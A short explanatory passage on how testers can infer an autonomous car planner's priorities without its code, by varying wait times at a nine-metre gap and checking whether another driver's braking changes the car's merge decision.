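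Testers can also work out a planner's priorities without seeing its code, by finding the point at which its decision changes. They could present a car with a nine-metre gap and vary how long it would have to wait for a better one. If the car waits up to 6 seconds but cuts in to avoid a longer wait, its planner treats that merge as equivalent to 6 seconds of delay. Testers could then repeat the test with a vehicle behind that has to brake much harder, keeping the danger to the tested car the same. If the car still switches at 6 seconds, its planner gives no weight to the other driver's braking.

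Keeping the danger the same is the difficult part, because a vehicle that struggles to brake is also more likely to hit the car in front. In simulation, testers could control for this by setting the planner to assume that the other driver is certain to stop in time. They would need a version of the company's planner that allows this setting, and they would have to repeat the test after each major update.
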